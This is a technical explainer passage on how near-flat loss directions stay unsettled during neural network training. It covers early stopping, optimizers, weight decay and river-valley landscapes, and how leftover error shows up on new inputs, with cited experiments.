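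Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* how similar the errors are. They treated gradient descent as having infinitely small steps and measured the risk, which is the expected squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones. Along each eigenvector v, the risk of early stopping has two parts:

(v·w)² exp(−2hτ) + (σ²/n)(1 − exp(−hτ))²/h,

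where w is the true weight vector, σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and n is the number of examples. The first part is the signal that training has not yet learned, and the second is the noise that it has absorbed. For ridge regression, 1/(1 + hτ) replaces exp(−hτ) in both.

The exponential e^(−hτ) is never larger than 1/(1 + hτ), so early stopping never leaves more signal unlearned than ridge regression does. It reaches at most 1.2985 times the fraction of the best fit that ridge regression reaches, so the noise part of its risk is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. The total risk of early stopping is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for any inputs, true weights and stopping time.

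If both methods use their best settings, and the true weights are random with no preferred direction, the ratio of their risks is between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, their minimum risks differed by less than half a percent.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) show in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that ridge regression can do much worse than early stopping. On some problems, even with the best possible penalty, its error on held-out inputs is larger by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples. However, *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that a well-chosen penalty can come close to the lowest achievable error in a setting where early stopping can't. These results are compatible because a method can stay within a constant factor of the best error without ever matching it.

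Ali and colleagues also worked out which penalty reproduces early stopping exactly. Along a direction of curvature h, it is

h/(exp(hτ) − 1).

When hτ is small, this is about 1/τ, the same as the ridge penalty. At hτ = 10, it is less than a thousandth of 1/τ. Stopping early therefore acts as a penalty almost entirely on the unsettled directions.

A neural network's weights don't all start at zero, so the matching penalty is on the distance from the initial weights. In unsettled directions, the initial weights act like a Bayesian prior. But the penalty depends on the curvatures, and so on the training inputs, whereas a true prior is fixed before anyone sees the data.

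### What changes the speed

**Learning-rate schedules.** If the learning rate changes during training, τ is the sum of the rates over all steps, which *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) calls "intrinsic time". A rate that falls linearly from its peak to zero gives half the τ of a rate held constant at that peak for the same number of steps. A common alternative, which holds the rate at its peak for 90 percent of the run and then lowers it linearly to zero, gives 95 percent. A lower rate also reduces the effect of gradient noise, so the low-rate part of a schedule can improve the loss while barely moving the parameters along near-flat directions.

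**Momentum.** Gradient descent with momentum adds to each step a fraction β of the previous one. In a near-flat direction, the gradient hardly changes from step to step, so the contributions add up to 1 + β + β² + …, or 1/(1 − β). With β = 0.9, the network moves ten times as fast, and the starting distance shrinks roughly as exp(−10hτ). Momentum also raises the stability limit to 2(1 + β)/η. Together, these two effects widen the range that T steps can settle from 2T to

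2T(1 + β)/(1 − β),

which is 38T for β = 0.9, or 3.8 million for 100,000 steps.

Tuning β to the problem can reduce the number of steps further. Goh shows that with the best settings, the number of steps grows as the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures, not as the ratio itself. For a ratio of a million, training takes on the order of a thousand steps, where plain gradient descent needs a million. The best β at that ratio is about 0.996, and choosing the best settings requires knowing both curvatures in advance.

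A preconditioned method multiplies the gradient by a matrix P before taking the step. The speed along a direction then depends on the eigenvalues of P^½HP^½, where H is the Hessian. Natural gradient descent uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix as P. Near a good fit, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian are almost equal, so the eigenvalues are close to 1 in every direction that has any curvature, and stiff and near-flat directions settle at about the same speed.

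In practice, practitioners add a small constant α to the Fisher matrix before inverting it, which changes the effective curvature from h to h/(h + α). With α = 0.0001, a direction with h = 0.000001 has an effective curvature of about 0.01, compared with almost 1 for a direction with h = 1. The ratio between them falls from a million to about a hundred.

Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, compared preconditioned and plain gradient descent in kernel regression, a form of least squares that fits smooth functions. With n training examples, the preconditioned method reaches the best possible rate of error in about log n steps, while plain gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows as a power of n. In one case their theorem covers, that power is 2/3, so with a million examples the preconditioned method takes about 14 steps and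 plain gradient descent takes 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Amari and colleagues treat this square root as a compromise between plain and natural gradient descent. In an idealized version that acts on the eigenvectors, a direction with curvature h would have effective curvature √h, so a millionfold range of curvatures would shrink to a thousandfold. But Adam rescales individual weights, and near-flat directions usually mix many weights, so it probably shrinks the range less.

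Muon, a newer optimizer, splits the gradient of each weight matrix into singular components and gives them all the same size. Near-flat directions with weak gradients therefore get much larger steps than they would under gradient descent. Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on a linear model in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. Gradient descent learned the dominant components of the data first, while Muon learned all components at the same rate. Every method eventually reached the same solution, so the choice of optimizer affected the result only when training stopped before then.

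Preconditioning can also move the weights along exactly flat directions. Take the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)², which doesn't change if w₁ rises by 2 and w₂ falls by 1. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent moves w₂ twice as fast as w₁ and stops at (0.2, 0.4), without moving along the flat direction. A method that moves both weights by equal amounts, as Adam roughly does, stops at (⅓, ⅓), so it does move along the flat direction. Both points have zero loss, so the data don't determine which one training reaches.

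The stability limit applies to preconditioned methods too, with the eigenvalues of P^½HP^½ in place of the ordinary curvatures. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) give the limit for AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*. Leaving out a small correction for the decay, it is

(2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. Adam averages past gradients instead of summing them, so momentum does not speed up the slow directions. But it raises the limit 19-fold for β₁ = 0.9, so the range that T steps can settle is again 38T. When Kalra and colleagues trained transformers with AdamW, the largest preconditioned curvature stayed at this limit as long as the learning rate was constant.

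### Weight decay as a second clock

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηc at each step, where c is the decay coefficient. If no gradient counteracts this decay, about exp(−cτ) of a weight's initial value is left after T steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay coefficient of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, cτ = 3 and about 5 percent is left. In the earlier example of a pixel that is black in every training image, the weights on that pixel would shrink almost to zero.

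Under plain gradient descent, weight decay with coefficient c raises the curvature in each direction from h to h + c. The influence of the starting value decays at the rate h + c, and the parameter settles at h/(h + c) times the value that best fits the data. Weight decay hardly affects directions much stiffer than c. In much flatter directions, it erases the starting value but leaves the parameter close to zero rather than at the best-fitting value.

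The same thing happens along the flat valley of the loss ½(ab − 1)². Without weight decay, a² − b² stays constant in the limit of small steps. With decay, it shrinks as exp(−2cτ), and the two weights slowly become equal.

A decay of 0.1 is still standard. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes it as typical for language models, and training reports from 2026 use it with both AdamW and Muon. The learning rates and the numbers of steps vary much more:

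- *HTMuon* (2026) trains GPT-2 small, an older language model that researchers often use for tests, for 10,000 steps with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0006. If the rate is constant, about 55 percent of an unmaintained initial value is left.
- *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) trains models of 30 to 600 million parameters on batches of about a million tokens. Its training budgets work out to between roughly 140 and 146,000 steps. At a constant rate of 0.0003, the shortest run would leave more than 99 percent and the longest about 1 percent.
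- *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) raises the batch size from 8 million to 32 million tokens after the first 200 billion tokens. From then on, a trillion tokens takes only about 31,000 steps.

So 100,000 steps is a reasonable figure for a long run, but 5 percent is not a general rule. The 5 percent figure also assumes a constant learning rate. If the rate falls linearly to zero instead, cτ is 1.5 and about 22 percent is left.

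The same calculation shows how long an update continues to affect the weights. Wang and Aitchison (2024) observed in *How to set AdamW's weight decay* that the weights are a moving average of past updates, weighted toward recent ones. The average reaches back about 1/(ηc) steps, or 33,000 in the example. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) finds that this timescale has far more effect than Adam's momentum settings on how strongly data from different stages of training influence the final model.

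Some weights may have no weight decay. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) did not apply it to the output layer or to the embeddings, which translate tokens into internal signals. Only the gradient can erase the starting values of those weights.

In their main experiment, Arefin and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters for 28,000 steps and applied a decay of 0.15 during the first 44 percent. By the end of that period, the decay alone would have reduced an initial value to about a hundred-millionth of its size if no updates had maintained it. The weight matrices were still 12 to 16 percent as large as in a run without decay, because new updates kept adding to them.

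Because Muon's updates have a roughly fixed size, each later update changed the smaller weights by a larger proportion. When the decay ended, the model's loss on held-out text was 0.26 nats (natural-log units) worse than without decay, but by the end of training it was 0.0275 nats better. The formula exp(−cτ) correctly describes how initial values fade, but not this effect on the speed of later learning.

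### Where the quadratic picture fails

The formula exp(−hτ) assumes that curvature stays constant during training, but it often changes. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier with extremely small steps, and its largest curvature rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Kalra and colleagues found signs of a similar rise in the language model OLMo-2 7B. They measured how far the model could move along its next update before the loss increased. After an early phase, this distance kept shrinking until the end of training.

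If the curvature h along a fixed direction changes during training, the exponent hτ becomes the sum of ηh over all the steps. An estimate based only on the final curvature can therefore be wrong. If the curvature was lower for most of the run, the direction is less settled than that estimate implies. The opposite can happen with cross-entropy loss, because the curvature falls as the network becomes confident. A direction that looks nearly flat at the end may have settled earlier, when its curvature was higher.

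Eigenvectors can also rotate during training, which mixes settled and unsettled directions. Meterez and colleagues could predict the loss with a fixed quadratic only over short stretches of training, so applying the formula to a whole run goes well beyond their result.

At the stability limit, the directions also stop being independent. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges once the largest curvature passes 2/η. In a network, it instead begins to bounce from side to side along the sharpest direction, then the curvature drops and the bouncing dies down. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* by including the third-order term of the loss. During the bouncing, the average gradient includes a push toward parameters where the largest curvature is smaller. This push can move the network along a near-flat direction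 whose own gradient is tiny.

For example, each step of gradient descent on the loss ½(ab − 1)² multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²(ab − 1)², where η is the learning rate. On the valley floor, ab = 1 and the weights don't move. But when they oscillate across the valley, a² − b² shrinks a little with each step and the weights move toward (1, 1). At (2, ½), the curvature across the valley is a² + b² = 4.25. If the learning rate is 0.5, the stability limit is 4, so a slight disturbance starts the oscillation. The weights then drift along the exactly flat floor until the curvature across it is below 4.

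Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived equations for the average path of a network whose weights oscillate during training, and found that the equations accurately predict long training runs. They tested only full-batch training, and deriving equivalent equations for minibatches is still an open problem.

Directions with exactly zero curvature need a different formula altogether. On the loss b⁴, the gradient is 4b³, and with small steps the distance from the best value after time τ is

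1/√(1/b₀² + 8τ),

where b₀ is the starting distance. After τ = 10,000, runs that start at 1 and at 2 both end at about 0.0035, so the starting point no longer matters even though h = 0 at the minimum. A run that starts at 0.001 has barely moved. On a quadratic loss, the curvature and the training time alone determine whether a direction is settled, but here it also depends on how far away the run began.

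## What is learned along near-flat directions before training stops?

An unsettled direction can still account for much of what a network learns. The product hτ gives the fraction of the distance to the best value that training covers, but the amount learned also depends on the distance itself. The slope is the curvature times that distance, so a nearly flat direction can still have a noticeable slope if its best value is far away.

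If two directions both have h = 0.000001 and the training time is 10,000, training covers about 1 percent of the distance to the best value along each. If the network starts 1 away from the best value along the first direction, it moves by 0.01 and the loss falls by about 0.00000001. If it starts 1,000 away along the second, it moves by 10 and the loss falls by about 0.01, and it is still learning along this direction when training stops.

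### Training without the stiffest directions

Early measurements suggested that near-flat directions contribute almost nothing to learning. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured how much of the gradient lies along a network's stiffest directions. They used one direction per image category, so ten for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and tested networks from a small fully connected one to ResNet-18. The share of the gradient's squared length in these ten directions started small but soon rose close to 1. The subspace they span changed little after about the first hundred steps.

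To first order, a gradient descent step lowers the loss by η times the squared length of the gradient, so a step along only these ten directions should lower it almost as much as a full step. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen mostly in this tiny subspace.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by training with some of the directions removed. They call the few stiffest directions the dominant subspace and all the others the bulk subspace. They trained three small networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on minibatches:

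- a three-layer fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits;
- a three-layer convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs;
- a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences labeled as positive or negative.

Once the dominant part made up more than 95 percent of the gradient's length, they compared ordinary SGD with two modified versions, recalculating the stiffest directions at every step. When they kept only the dominant part of each update, the loss stopped falling and in the long run rose slightly. With only the bulk part, the loss fell about as well as under ordinary SGD, even though this discarded most of each update. The networks still had plenty to learn at this point, as the convolutional network classified only about 53 percent of its training images correctly and the transformer about 69 percent of its sentences.

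The reason is minibatch noise, which Song and colleagues illustrate with the loss

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²).

Each minibatch randomly adds 100xy to the loss or subtracts it, and the learning rate is 0.0001. When y is 0.5, this noise keeps x about 0.01 away from its best value of zero. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is 10 along x and 0.5 along y, so 99.9 percent of its length is in the stiff direction, x. One step along x lowers the loss by about 0.01, and a step along y lowers it by only 0.000025, as the 2018 argument would predict. But the next minibatches push x away from zero again, so only the gains along y accumulate.

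The experiments support this explanation. When Song and colleagues switched the fully connected network from minibatches to the full dataset, the share of the gradient along the stiffest directions quickly fell to almost zero, yet full-batch and minibatch training followed nearly the same path. With a larger learning rate, full-batch gradients lined up with the stiffest directions because the network was oscillating along them at the stability limit. Removing those directions again did not hurt training.

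Momentum and Adam make larger moves in the bulk. For the transformer, Song and colleagues measured the effective learning rate in each subspace over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training:

| Method | Dominant subspace | Bulk subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.47 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.7 |

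The methods with higher bulk rates trained faster. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the two parts of the update separately and found the same division. The bulk part mainly affected training speed, and the dominant part mainly affected stability. *AMUSE* (2026) extended the measurement to a 124-million-parameter language model trained with Muon. The gradient lay largely along the 30 stiffest directions, but their share of the actual update was only about 0.01.

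These experiments show that some bulk directions have a persistent slope, but not how flat those directions are. Removing the ten stiffest directions leaves a bulk that includes everything from the eleventh stiffest direction to the exactly flat ones. The language model that Meterez and colleagues measured has roughly 8,000 large eigenvalues, so removing 30 directions would leave nearly all of them in the bulk. Much of the progress could therefore come from moderately stiff directions that settle during the run. Removing the stiffest thousand or ten thousand directions would be a more informative test.

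### The river valley

Language models seem to have a similar landscape. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) compare it to a river at the bottom of a steep valley. They define the river as a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest eigenvector of the Hessian. A network bounces between the valley walls while moving slowly downstream.

The simplest example is the loss ½γx² − y, where γ is the curvature of the valley walls. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) also uses it. The river is the line x = 0. The curvature along it is zero, so hτ stays at zero, but the slope is always −1, so no value of y minimizes the loss. After training time τ, y has increased by τ and the loss along the river has fallen by τ.

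Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, work out the effect of noise with a slightly more general loss,

ℓ(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x².

Here c(y) is the height of the valley floor and a(y) is the curvature of the walls. Each step of SGD multiplies x by 1 − ηa and adds noise with variance η²σ², where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. These effects balance when the variance of x is

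ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)) ≈ ησ²/(2a).

The average loss from bouncing is a/2 times this variance, or about ησ²/4. The curvature a cancels because steeper walls keep x closer to the floor but raise the loss at any given distance from it.

Suppose the floor falls by 0.01 per unit of y, with a = 1, σ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Bouncing adds about 0.025 to the loss. Each step moves y by 0.001 and lowers the floor by 0.00001, so it takes 2,500 steps to lower the floor by as much as bouncing raises the loss. If the learning rate then drops to 0.01, the amount added by bouncing falls to about 0.0025 within a few hundred steps. The loss drops suddenly, but the progress along the floor came from the long period at the higher rate. Wen and colleagues use this to explain why the loss stays high for most of the run and then drops steeply when a schedule holds the learning rate constant and lowers it only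 at the end.

The walls can also affect movement along the floor. The average slope along y is

c′(y) + (ησ²/4) × a′(y)/a(y),

where the primes denote derivatives. If the valley narrows downstream, the second term pushes the network back toward the wider part. In the example, it cancels the downhill slope when a′/a = 0.4, and y stops moving. Halving the learning rate halves the push, and y starts to move again. A persistent slope therefore doesn't guarantee progress when training is noisy.

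Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to look for such a valley. They held the learning rate constant and measured the loss along a straight line between the weights after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss was lower in the middle than at either end, as it would be between two points on opposite walls. When they lowered the learning rate over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell steadily along the line. Dremov et al. (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, also found support for the river-valley picture in visualizations of the loss. But a line between two checkpoints combines many eigenvectors, so it can't isolate the slope along a particular near-flat direction.

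A test by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence of a persistent slope. They trained GPT-2 small with peak learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 for various numbers of steps, always ending at the same learning rate so that bouncing would add a similar amount to the loss. The loss on held-out text depended mostly on τ, the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and kept falling as τ increased. At the same τ, smaller peak rates gave slightly lower losses, which suggests that the valley narrows slightly. These runs covered only the early part of training.

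Liu and colleagues also estimated how many directions act as walls. In another set of runs, the final loss rose by about 110 times the final learning rate. They divided this increase by the estimated increase from bouncing along a single direction, which gave about 5 million directions, or 4 percent of the parameters. The estimate is rough because it treats Adam as a simpler method without momentum and assumes equal noise in every direction. It implies that noise along the other 96 percent adds little to the increase in loss, but not that those directions slope downhill.

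Lu and colleagues prove that momentum raises the largest usable learning rate in a river valley by about the same factor as on a quadratic loss, even though the valley can curve.

### Uncertain and predictable words

Wen and colleagues suggest that the steep walls come from words that are hard to predict and the flat floor comes from words that are nearly certain. They illustrate this with an artificial language in which every text is a city followed by a resident's name. The model has a separate adjustable score for each city-name pair and converts the scores into probabilities.

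At the best fit, the curvatures for one city add up to 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each name. The total is 0.5 for two equally likely names, but only about 0.02 if one name has a probability of 99 percent. Averaging the loss over all cities divides each of these curvatures by the number of cities.

The loss can still have a slope when predictions are nearly certain, because the score that minimizes it is far away. Suppose a city always has the same name, and z is the log odds of predicting that name. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which keeps falling as z grows. If gradient descent starts at z = 0, the probability of a wrong name is about 1 percent at τ = 100 and 0.01 percent at τ = 10,000. The curvature h falls roughly as 1/τ, so the current value of hτ stays near 1. The starting value of z soon stops mattering, but z keeps growing as long as training continues.

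Wen and colleagues then turned the artificial data into sentences and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. Lowering the rate helped more for cities with less predictable names (the rank correlation between improvement and uncertainty was 0.388). For the most predictable cities, the average loss was slightly higher with the falling rate than with the constant one. These results fit the idea that lowering the rate reduces bouncing but slows progress along the floor. They are moderate evidence from artificial data, and the experiment compared losses without measuring the curvature or slope for different words in ordinary text.

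### How curvature changes during pretraining

The valley changes during training. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models based on the LLaMA-2 architecture with 93 and 170 million parameters, trained on 50 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. The largest curvatures were high just after the first update and then fell sharply, and the same early fall appeared in models with up to 530 million parameters. This is the opposite of the rise that Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found in full-batch training.

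Batch size mattered more later in training. After 20,480 steps, the 170-million-parameter models trained on larger batches had lower losses, but their losses rose faster when the weights moved in a random direction. The models trained on the largest batches (7.8 million tokens) had also seen 16 times as much text as those trained on the smallest (0.49 million).

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues increased the batch size at different points in training. The runs' loss curves had converged when compared at the same later step. They note that their theory can't fully explain this, but the river-valley model predicts it. Runs with the same learning rate have the same τ at a given step, so they should have moved equally far along the floor. Once their batch sizes are also equal, the noise should add the same amount to the loss.

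Zhou and colleagues also tried dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or dividing the learning rate by 4 while multiplying the batch size by 4. All three changes produced nearly the same loss curve. They attribute this to the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which sets the amount of noise and is the same in all three cases. But training time per token is also the same in all three, so the comparison can't separate the effect of less noise from that of slower movement along the floor.

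Zhou and colleagues measured the largest curvatures and the shape of the loss along random directions, but not the slopes along near-flat directions. The average curvature over random directions is the mean of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, so a few stiff directions can dominate it. So a wider valley in a plot of the loss along random directions doesn't show which directions became flatter or whether the network was still learning along them.

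### Directions with almost no slope

Most bulk directions may have almost no slope, even if a few have enough to keep training going. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) describes a random walk that avoided the stiffest directions in the weight space of a ten-class classifier with about 23.6 million parameters. The loss stayed nearly constant. This is consistent with the bulk-only training of Song and colleagues. With that many parameters, a random direction typically has only about 0.0002 of its length along any particular direction, so a random walk would almost entirely miss a few useful slopes. Gradient descent follows those slopes because the gradient points along them.

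Near a good fit with cross-entropy loss, minibatch noise along an eigenvector has a variance of roughly h/B, where B is the number of examples in a minibatch, so the noise, like the slope, is weak in near-flat directions. Over a run of plain SGD, the random steps add up to a typical distance of √(ηhτ/B) as long as the direction is unsettled. With h = 0.000001, τ = 10,000, a learning rate of 1 and batches of 100 examples, that distance is 0.01. A network that started at a distance of 1 from the best value would still be about that far away when training stopped.

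## When does an unsettled direction change behavior on new inputs?

A network can be far from the best value along a near-flat direction and still fit its training data almost perfectly. The remaining distance changes its behavior on a new input only if the output at that input responds strongly to movement along the direction.

The calculation is exact for a linearized network, which replaces the real network with its straight-line approximation around the best-fitting weights. Let gᵢ(x) be the sensitivity of the output at input x to direction i, meaning the change in output per unit of distance moved along eigenvector i. After training time τ, the network is still exp(−hᵢτ)sᵢ away from the best value along that direction, where sᵢ is the starting distance. Its output at x therefore differs from what unlimited training would give by

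Σᵢ gᵢ(x) × exp(−hᵢτ) × sᵢ.

This difference is the leftover error. With squared loss, the curvature hᵢ is the mean squared sensitivity over the training inputs. Moving a distance s from the best fit along direction i changes the output on each training input by gᵢ(x)s, which raises the average loss by half the average of gᵢ(x)²s². By the definition of curvature, this rise is also ½hᵢs².

A direction is therefore near-flat because the outputs on the training inputs barely respond to it. New inputs may respond much more. For a training time of 10,000 and a starting distance of 1, the squared leftover error from a single direction is:

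| Curvature h | Average over training inputs | New input with sensitivity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000014 | 0.14 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.98 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 | 1.00 |

When h is 0.000001, a typical training input has a sensitivity of about 0.001, so the new input in the table is a thousand times more sensitive. Such inputs are rare in the training distribution. If the mean squared sensitivity over the whole distribution is 0.000001, at most one input in a million can have a sensitivity of 1 or more.

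Held-out inputs are therefore a poor test for this kind of error, unless the direction is flat only because the training set is small. In that case, its mean squared sensitivity on held-out inputs can be much larger than h, so the leftover error can appear there too.

### How new inputs become sensitive

In the earlier linear model that reads two neighboring pixels, suppose the pixels have a correlation of 0.999999. The curvature for raising one weight while lowering the other is then only 0.000001. If a camera fault makes the pixels vary independently, with the same mean square as before, the mean squared sensitivity to that change in weights rises to 1, and the leftover error grows from about 0.001 to about 1.

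Something similar happens in genetics. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly duplicate each other, so researchers usually cluster them and keep one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that kept different variants.

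The models were about equally accurate on held-out people from the mainly British population that supplied the training data. Their accuracy varied much more on people from outside that population, and the rank correlation between their accuracies in the two groups was only 0.135. Replacing a variant with its near-duplicate amounts to moving weight along a near-flat direction, although here the researchers set the position along it instead of leaving it to training.

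Their simulated epidemic shows how the starting point can determine the result. The model has two parameters: the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data therefore determine β − 1/D well but barely constrain β and D individually.

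In an epidemic model, a transmission rate β of 0.2 per day with an infectious period D of 10 days gives the same early growth rate, 0.1 per day, as β = 0.6 with D = 2. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD. This is 15 percent for the first pair and 1.5 percent for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the starting value of D determined which pair the fit reached, and the predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude.

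The true parameters are known in this simulation, so we can tell which forecast is right. In general, the leftover error is only the difference from the fully trained network, which can also be wrong on new inputs. An unsettled direction may therefore make predictions better or worse than the fully trained network's.

With cross-entropy loss, the network's confidence also matters. For two categories, h is the average of p(1 − p)gᵢ(x)², where p is the predicted probability of one category and gᵢ(x) is now the sensitivity of the log odds. If p is 0.9999 on every training input, a direction with h = 0.000001 can have a mean squared sensitivity of 0.01. A shift of 0.1 in the log odds makes no practical difference to these confident predictions. But on a new input where the network is undecided, the same shift can change the answer, even if the log odds are no more sensitive there than on the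 training inputs.

### Weights that the data leave free

The weights on a pixel that is black in every training image are the extreme case, since h is zero and gradient descent on the loss alone never moves them.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studies such weights in Bayesian neural networks. These networks average the predictions of many sets of weights drawn from the posterior, the distribution over weights that Bayes' rule gives from a prior and the training data. If the data don't constrain a weight, its posterior is the same as its prior. Each sampled network then has a random value for that weight, much like a trained network in which the weight still has its initial value.

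The Bayesian average correctly classified 44 percent of the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 69 percent for ordinary training. On uncorrupted held-out photographs, the Bayesian average was more accurate by over 5 percentage points.

To find the cause, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits along the 50 pixel patterns that vary least in the training images. This made the Bayesian average much less accurate but hardly affected an ordinary network. Noise along the 50 patterns that vary most affected both about equally. MNIST has dozens of pixels that are always black, so the 50 least variable patterns are probably constant, which would make the corresponding directions exactly flat.

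A second experiment is more directly relevant to near-flat directions. Izmailov and colleagues changed the prior on the first layer so that weights could vary widely only along patterns that vary widely in the training images. On CIFAR-10, where pixel patterns are more likely to be nearly constant than exactly constant, the new prior improved accuracy on most kinds of corrupted images, especially noisy ones. For a convolutional network on MNIST digits with Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 32.7 to 58.3 percent.

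The new prior helped that network much less with fog and extra brightness. These corruptions shift the average brightness of the whole image, so their effect depends on the sum of the weights in each filter.

Ordinary training did better partly because weight decay shrinks unconstrained weights toward zero. It remained competitive even without weight decay, because the initial weights were small. When Izmailov and colleagues trained without weight decay and drew the initial weights from ranges as narrow as ±0.001 and as wide as ±1, narrower ranges gave better accuracy on most corruptions. This is consistent with the factor sᵢ in the formula, although the size of the initial weights also affects what the rest of the network learns.

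### Scoring inputs with local ensembles

If the starting distances are independent and random, with a mean of zero and a typical size of s, the leftover error at x has a variance of

s² × Σᵢ gᵢ(x)² exp(−2hᵢτ).

Settled directions add almost nothing, so the variance is roughly s² times the sum of the squared sensitivities to the unsettled ones.

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, use nearly the same sum to find inputs on which a trained network's predictions are unreliable. Their method first estimates the m stiffest eigenvectors of the Hessian. For each test input, it calculates the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights and removes the part that lies along those m eigenvectors. The length of what remains is the score:

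score(x) = √(gₘ₊₁(x)² + gₘ₊₂(x)² + …).

Madras and colleagues prove that the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the linearized output when the weights move randomly by the same typical amount along each remaining direction. These random changes produce a "local ensemble" of slightly different networks with nearly the same training loss. The score can be computed from one trained network without building the ensemble.

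The value of m sets a sharp boundary between settled and unsettled directions. If m is too small, the score includes directions that the data constrain well, and if it is too large, the score leaves out some that matter. Madras and colleagues chose m partly by how many eigenvectors fit in memory and did not base it on the length of training.

They first tried the method on a noisy sine wave, training 20 small networks on points between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2. They then tested whether the score was higher for inputs outside these ranges. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random outside input scores higher than a random inside one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For one of the networks, removing only two eigenvectors gave an AUC above 0.9. Removing ten worked best, and removing more made the results worse.

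For four standard tabular datasets, researchers trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds and compared the average score for each test input with the spread of the networks' predictions. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both Boston house prices and abalone age, and 0.50 for diabetes. So the score from a single network gives some indication of how much separately trained networks disagree, though this was tested only on inputs held out from the same datasets.

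In the next experiment, which did use new inputs, Madras and colleagues added columns to the tables. Each was a weighted average of two existing columns, so a network could use either the new column or the two original ones. In some test inputs, they drew the new column's value independently, which broke this relationship. The score identified these inputs better than three methods based on the distance to the nearest familiar example. It still worked fairly well when they added noise to the new columns, which gives the exactly flat directions a slight curvature.

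The results were much weaker for photographs of celebrities. Madras and colleagues trained networks with 1.37 million parameters on sets in which the label always matched another attribute. In one set, for example, all the men wore glasses and none of the women did. They then looked for test photographs that broke the match. They tried two versions of the score, one using the gradient of the prediction and one using the gradient of the loss:

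| Label and matching attribute | AUC, prediction version | AUC, loss version | Network's error when the match is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, glasses | 0.36 | 0.77 | 98% |
| Male, hat | 0.54 | 0.68 | 96% |
| Attractive, glasses | 0.52 | 0.45 | 90% |
| Attractive, hat | 0.58 | 0.46 | 93% |

The prediction version, which corresponds to the formula for leftover error, was close to chance or worse. One likely reason is that the networks' mistakes were consistent. A network that is wrong on 98 percent of these photographs has learned to detect glasses instead of sex. It is responding strongly to something in the training data, not to a random remainder from the starting weights, so other networks trained the same way would probably make the same mistake. Madras and colleagues suggest another reason, that some of these networks had not trained close enough to a minimum, since their Hessians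 had sizable negative eigenvalues.

The score also helped choose which images to label. Madras and colleagues started with 20 labeled images of digits or clothing and repeatedly added the ten highest-scoring images from a random pool of 500. Networks trained this way made fewer errors than networks trained with randomly chosen additions.

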